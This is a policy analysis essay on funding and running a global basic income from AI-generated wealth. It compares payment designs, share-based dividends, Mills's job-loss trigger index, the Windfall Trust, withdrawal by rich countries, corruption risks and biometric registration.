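Equal Right would pay everyone and use taxes to do the targeting, since a few thousand companies and rich people are easier to assess than billions of poor people. This works only if the taxes succeed, because the scheme also pays the rich and would not recover that money if they avoided the taxes.

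Another option is to pay only people who lose their jobs to AI. Alex Bores, a candidate for the US Congress in 2026, proposed an "AI dividend" that would work as insurance for such workers. A global version that paid $500 a month to 40 million people would cost $240 billion a year, about a twelfth of the cost of $30 a month for everyone. But the fund would have to decide which job losses AI caused. A call centre in Manila that loses its American client can show a cancelled contract, but a graduate whom nobody hired or a shopkeeper whose customers worked at the call centre has no such proof.

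Bores's plan is one of several that prompted *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the Collective Intelligence Project's survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about how to share wealth from AI. If the budget were limited, 55 per cent would prefer to give more to fewer people in genuine need. A fund should serve the poorest regions first, according to 64 per cent, even if AI had not caused their poverty. A survey company recruited the respondents from internet users, and two-thirds were under 35, so the results provide little evidence about the opinions of the people such a fund would pay first.

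### One amount or different amounts

Suppose three countries have equal populations but very different incomes. Prices are 40 per cent of the American level in the poor country, 50 per cent in the middle-income country and 100 per cent in the rich country. A tax of 1.8 per cent of output gives a global fund enough to pay an average of $30 a month per person.

| Dollars a month per person | Poor country | Middle-income country | Rich country |
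|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 83 | 667 | 4,167 |
| Tax paid to the fund | 1.50 | 12.20 | 76.30 |
| **Same dollar amount** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Value at American prices | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| **Equal purchasing power** | 19 | 24 | 47 |
| Value at American prices | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| **$30 floor plus 5% of national output** | 34 | 63 | 238 |
| Value at American prices | 85 | 127 | 238 |

Payments with equal purchasing power shift money towards the rich country, although they sound fairest. People there pay in $46 more than they receive if everyone gets $30, but only $29 more if payments have equal purchasing power, so the other two countries lose more than a third of the transfer. If payments differ by country, people also have a reason to register in a richer country than the one they live in, and governments have a reason to dispute the price statistics.

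Frankman and Equal Right both propose a single amount. Its main practical advantage is that everyone knows the correct sum. If the payment is $30, a recipient who gets $20 can tell that someone has taken $10. Its main weakness is that it does very little for a displaced worker in a rich country.

Adding national schemes on top, as Equal Right also wants, addresses that weakness. In the example, the rich country's scheme adds $208 a month and the poor country's adds only $4, so the floor matters most where the national scheme is weakest. A government could respond to the floor by cutting its own benefits, so an agreement would need a rule against this.

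### Cash, shares or computing power

Sam Altman said on 30 April 2026 that he no longer believed in a basic income as strongly as before, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as Weeks quotes him in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. Compute means the capacity of the chips that run AI. TechSpot described an earlier version of the idea, in which each person would get a share of a future AI model's capacity, which they could use, resell or donate.

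A translator in Nairobi might make good use of such a slice of AI capacity. A farmer without electricity would have to sell it, and would receive cash minus a broker's fee. The price would fall if hundreds of millions of people sold at the same time, or if chips became abundant. If AI companies with $500 billion of yearly sales gave away a tenth of their capacity, each person's slice would be worth about $6 a year.

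The case for giving people compute is stronger if companies ration access to the best AI. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considers access to AI to be as fundamental to taking part in the economy as literacy or electricity. But the company that runs the chips would still decide which model people could use, and it could close their accounts. Weeks warns that such private schemes could make people dependent on companies for what they should receive as citizens.

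Shares, or universal basic capital, are easier to value. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies for a public fund. Value the Markets' *Senator Bernie Sanders Proposes Wealth Fund to Benefit Americans from AI Profits* puts the fund's value at about $7 trillion and its yearly payout at 5 per cent, or just over $1,000 per American. The same payout would be $42 a year if shared among everyone in the world. Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes a similar global fund.

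Ownership can also give people a stronger legal claim. Alaska's politicians can cut the state's dividend because residents do not own the fund. By contrast, according to Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution*, tribal law protects the payments that the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians makes from its casino revenue. Members receive between $3,000 and $6,000 twice a year, and the tribe holds children's payments in trust until they grow up.

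#### Why people should not be able to sell their shares

A share that pays $10 a month is worth about $3,000 at a 4 per cent return. Someone who needs $200 for medicine today might sell it for $200, and the buyer would earn 60 per cent a year.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova writes that most people, short of cash and unfamiliar with markets, sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped create the Russian oligarchs. Czechoslovakia's vouchers worked better, which she attributes to a public information campaign and a more stable economy. Even there, some investment fund managers later stripped their funds of assets, so a ban on selling would protect people only if someone also supervised the managers.

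Growiec and colleagues recommend a ban on transferring shares. The ban would also have to stop people from pledging their shares to lenders, because a loan repaid with all future dividends is effectively a sale.

The United States imposed a similar restriction in 1971, when Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional and village corporations and banned them from selling the shares for 20 years. Congress later extended the ban for each corporation until its shareholders vote to end it. The restriction has kept the corporations under Native ownership, but children born after 1971 did not automatically receive shares. A global fund would have to issue each person a share at birth and cancel it at death.

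Banning people from selling or borrowing against their shares would also stop them from using the shares to raise a lump sum. Lump sums helped Kenyan villagers start businesses. Letting people draw a year or two of dividends in advance would help, and they would still keep their shares.

### Permanent or triggered by job loss

A permanent payment needs money now, while AI's effect on employment is still uncertain. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an American tax that would start only in a crisis. Companies would hand over a small part of their shares, or the same value in cash, and the money would support people and the government's budget. An index would decide when:

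*index = (100 − E) + (U6 − U3) + 2 × (price inflation − wage growth) × E/100*

*E* is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. *U3* is the standard unemployment rate, and *U6* also includes people who have recently stopped looking for work and those who want full-time work but can find only part-time work. Mills puts the healthy level of the index at 22. The tax would start once the index had stayed above 37 for six months, and stop when it fell below 33. Mills estimates that the index would have peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis and at nearly 30 in the pandemic, so neither would have started the tax.

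The quarterly rate would be 0.01 per cent of a company's shares for each point above 22, up to 0.49 per cent. At 37 points, the rate would be 0.15 per cent a quarter, or 0.6 per cent a year.

| Hypothetical situation | Out of work | Underemployed | Wage loss | Index | Above 37? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mills's healthy economy | 20 | 3 | −1.6 | 21.4 | No |
| One in eight workers aged 25 to 54 loses their job | 30 | 5 | 0 | 35 | No |
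| Pay falls 10% relative to prices within a year | 20 | 3 | 16 | 39 | Yes |
| Pay stays at that lower level the next year | 20 | 3 | 0 | 23 | No |

As the last two rows show, the tax would stop once wages settled at their new low level, because the index measures how fast pay is falling, not how far it has fallen. High inflation from an oil shock could also push the index up, even if AI had no effect on jobs or pay. The index would also barely count jobseekers under 25, because its employment figure covers only ages 25 to 54 and subtracting *U3* from *U6* largely cancels out active jobseekers. Yet the evidence of reduced hiring so far is clearest for that age group.

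Help would also arrive late. Someone who lost a job just as the index passed 37 would wait at least six months, and perhaps nine because companies pay quarterly. Their unemployment benefits would usually have run out by then. The first payments would also be small. In Mills's scenario, the tax starts in 2032 at 0.176 per cent a quarter on companies worth $96 trillion, and 280 million adults share 60 per cent of the revenue, or about $120 a month each. The plan's headline figure of $13,630 a year is for 2050 and assumes that shares rise by 7 per cent a year throughout a lasting employment crisis.

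A faster trigger can start payments when there is no recession. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the American government send people money when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous year. This rule would start payments early in most recessions, but it would also have started them in July 2024, and no recession followed.

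#### Who measures, and who might cheat

Mills relies mainly on data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose head President Trump dismissed in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. Mills suggests using private data as a check. No single company could move the index much, but all large companies would gain if it stayed just below 37, so they would have a reason to lobby for changes in how the government calculates it. Some companies might move abroad as the index approached 37.

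In a global scheme, governments would have their own reasons to misreport unemployment. A country that received more money when unemployment rose could exaggerate its job losses, and one that had to contribute more could hide them by counting people on training courses as employed. Accurate figures would also be misleading, because a Kenyan data labeller who loses a contract and sells vegetables instead still counts as employed under the usual definition.

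OpenAI suggested fast-response safety nets in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The blog post *OpenAI Wants to Give Everyone a Stake in AI* says they would start automatically when job displacement reaches a set level. *Policy Analysis*, an unsigned critique, objects that OpenAI does not say who would define the measures. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents the ideas as an early starting point for discussion.

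A small permanent payment with an automatic increase would avoid some of these problems. For example, a fund could always pay everyone $30 a month and add $2 for each percentage point by which the share of the world's adults in work fell below its five-year average. A fall of five points would add $10 to each monthly payment, at an extra cost of $1 trillion a year. Because the payment would rise gradually, nobody would gain much by keeping the figure just short of a threshold. The fund would already have a list of recipients, which many governments lacked in the pandemic. It would still need a reserve to cover the increases, and many poor countries report employment figures late or not at all.

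### Who would run it

The choice of institution affects how a fund gets its money and who can stop it. The Global Justice Project's *Chapter 2. How to Get There* proposes a new international institution, the Global Justice Fund, though mainly to pay for education, health and climate infrastructure. De Schutter supports a Global Fund for Social Protection, which is usually understood as a way to help poor countries' governments pay for their own schemes. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit organisation, is exploring a global fund for wealth from AI.

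| Who runs it | Main advantage | Main weakness | Similar proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty body | Members have a legal duty to contribute | Slow to negotiate, and members can leave | Global Justice Project |
| UN agency | Already has staff in most countries | Depends on member states for money and access | Grimalda and colleagues |
| National governments | Already have tax offices and registers | Can divert money or exclude opponents | De Schutter |
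| Private trust | Can start without a treaty | Cannot tax, and voters cannot remove its managers | Yelizarova |

In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 52 per cent of respondents wanted a small team of experts to run a new fund, but 69 per cent wanted a large representative council to run it once it operated worldwide. Only 11 per cent wanted governments to appoint the council's members. Corruption was the most common worry. Asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 per cent chose cash sent directly to people and 9 per cent chose government grants or better public services. But when asked what their own community should get if AI automated many jobs, 57 per cent chose free public services and only 10 per cent chose cash. The project suspects people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them.

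#### The Windfall Trust's global dividend

The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes the organisation's aim as a safety net for everyone in the world against job loss from AI. Anna Yelizarova, its founding researcher, proposes a global investment fund that would pay regular dividends and give every person a legal claim to a share. In an earlier talk, *Windfall Trust*, she says the fund's assets would belong to all of humanity and the poorest people would receive a basic income first.

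As the fund grew, it would raise this income floor and extend it to more people. Paying $10 a month to the poorest billion people would cost $120 billion a year, while paying everyone would cost $1 trillion. The trust could therefore begin long before AI profits were large enough for a universal payment. But it would start as a targeted scheme, with the usual difficulty of identifying who is poor, and people in rich countries might wait decades for a dividend.

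Yelizarova thinks the original Windfall Clause is too easy to evade. She prefers a mix of public shareholdings, taxes and a new kind of licence. Under the licence, AI providers would require large companies that automate much of their workforce to pay into the fund or lose access to the most advanced systems. A company could avoid paying by switching to a provider without such a rule or by running a freely available model on its own computers.

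She accepts that countries reluctant to give up sovereignty would resist the fund, but expects a crisis to change what is politically possible. Forty-four countries agreed to create the IMF and the World Bank in 1944, after the Depression and during the Second World War. The comparison supports having a plan ready. However, the United States backed those institutions and had great influence over them, whereas it would be the largest payer into a global dividend.

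#### The UN poverty roadmap

De Schutter's June 2026 roadmap includes basic income among its 80 measures for ending poverty without relying on economic growth. Third World Network lists basic income alongside stronger public services, a job guarantee and shorter working hours. Bashur (2026) reports in *BIEN Collaboration with the UN Special Rapporteur* that BIEN, Equal Right and the University of Bath wrote the detailed profile of basic income with De Schutter's office. Much of the UN material on the policy therefore comes from its campaigners.

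Bashur also writes that the roadmap "was adopted" at the ILO in Geneva on 22 April, but governments have not committed themselves to a basic income. De Schutter calls the event a high-level gathering and takes sole responsibility for the roadmap's contents. He presented the roadmap to the UN Human Rights Council on 25 June, according to the University of Reading, but this does not oblige any country to act on it.

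Under the roadmap's job guarantee, the state would offer paid work, for example in care or environmental repair, to anyone who wanted it. This may be more popular than a basic income. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 52 per cent preferred a future with guaranteed jobs and 39 per cent one with a guaranteed income. However, a job guarantee helps only people who can work, and if AI did the same tasks better, some of the jobs would exist only to keep people busy.

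### When a rich country leaves

If a country leaves and the fund stops paying its residents, the payment for everyone else becomes:

*new payment = old payment × (1 − country's share of revenue) ÷ (1 − its share of recipients)*

The United States produces about a quarter of world output and has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If it left a global scheme funded by a flat tax on output, a payment of $30 a month would fall to about $23. To keep it at $30, the remaining members would have to raise their tax rate by more than a quarter, which might lead others to leave.

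The United States would save more than $600 billion a year by withdrawing, even after subtracting the payments its residents would lose. Existing international penalties are tiny by comparison. A country that falls two years behind with its UN contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly. When the United States announced that it was leaving the World Health Organization, no one could make it stay, and the organisation cut its next two-year budget by about a fifth.

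Remaining members could still tax the departing country's companies on what they sell abroad. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Garman to base companies' contributions on their sales in each country, so that moving headquarters would not change what they owe. If the United States left, this would recover only part of the money, because American companies make most of their sales at home. The United States might also retaliate with tariffs.

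Building up an investment fund before promising a large payment gives better protection, since a member that left would not get back what it had paid in. But a country that hosted the fund's assets could freeze them, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Spreading the assets across several countries and requiring a few years' notice of departure would reduce the damage but not remove it.

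### Corrupt and hostile governments

Sending money straight to people's phones bypasses the finance ministry, but the government still licenses the phone companies, issues identity papers and controls the exchange of dollars for local currency. If a dollar buys 40 pesos on the street and the government forces the fund to accept 20, it keeps half of every payment. Natasha Hall, Karam Shaar and Munqeth Othman Agha estimated that Syria's government captured about half of each aid dollar this way when it was exchanged for local currency in 2020.

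A government could also invent recipients. In a country of 20 million people, 2 million false names at $30 a month would bring in $720 million a year. Auditors could visit a random sample of recipients to check that they exist, but only if the government let them in.

Equal Right acknowledges that some governments will be less willing to cooperate than others. If a government blocked the payments entirely, the fund could save the money in people's names until it could pay them. For 26 million North Koreans, the fund would set aside about $9.4 billion a year. This would preserve their claim but leave them without help when they needed it, and whoever ruled the country next would be tempted to take the growing sum.

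### Paying each person once

Equal Right would let people register themselves and choose to be paid through a bank account, mobile money or a smartcard. Mobile money began on a large scale in Kenya in 2007 and now reaches many people without a bank account. But according to the World Bank, about 1.3 billion adults worldwide still had neither kind of account in 2024. About 800 million people have no official proof of identity.

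Phone numbers alone cannot prevent duplicate claims, because one person can own three phones and a family can share one. Biometric checks compare a new applicant's fingerprints or irises with those of everyone already registered. Registering 8.3 billion people this way would involve about 34 billion billion comparisons. Even if the check wrongly matched two strangers only once in a trillion comparisons, there would be about 34 million false matches, each of which could deny someone a payment.

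Separate registers for 200 countries of equal size would reduce the false matches to about 170,000, but someone could then claim in two countries undetected.

The best-known private attempt is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Altman co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns them into a code, which World uses to check that the person has not registered before. People who register can receive World's own cryptocurrency, which has fallen from a peak of $11.82 in March 2024 to about $0.25, according to Coinlive. A global payment could use an iris check like this without using the currency.

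The privacy problems are more inherent to iris scanning, because people can't change their irises after a leak as they would a password. World says that it deletes the photographs by default and splits the codes between several organisations. Kenya nevertheless suspended World's registrations in 2023, and in 2025 its High Court ordered World to delete the data collected there. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority banned World from paying people for scans because the money could influence their consent. That pressure would be much greater with a basic income, since refusing a scan could mean losing an income for life.

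A register can also endanger people if it reaches the wrong government. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the UN refugee agency had collected data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed it to Myanmar, the country they had fled.

Strict checks can also exclude genuine claimants without stopping much fraud. When the Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring fingerprint checks for subsidised food, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found that fraud did not initially fall, but that people who had not yet linked an identity number to their ration cards received about 10 per cent less food.

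A global scheme could accept several kinds of proof, such as birth records, identity cards or the word of trusted neighbours, and tolerate some duplicate claims. If 1 per cent of people received two payments of $30 a month instead of one, the fund would lose about $30 billion a year. If checks wrongly excluded 1 per cent, 83 million people would get nothing.
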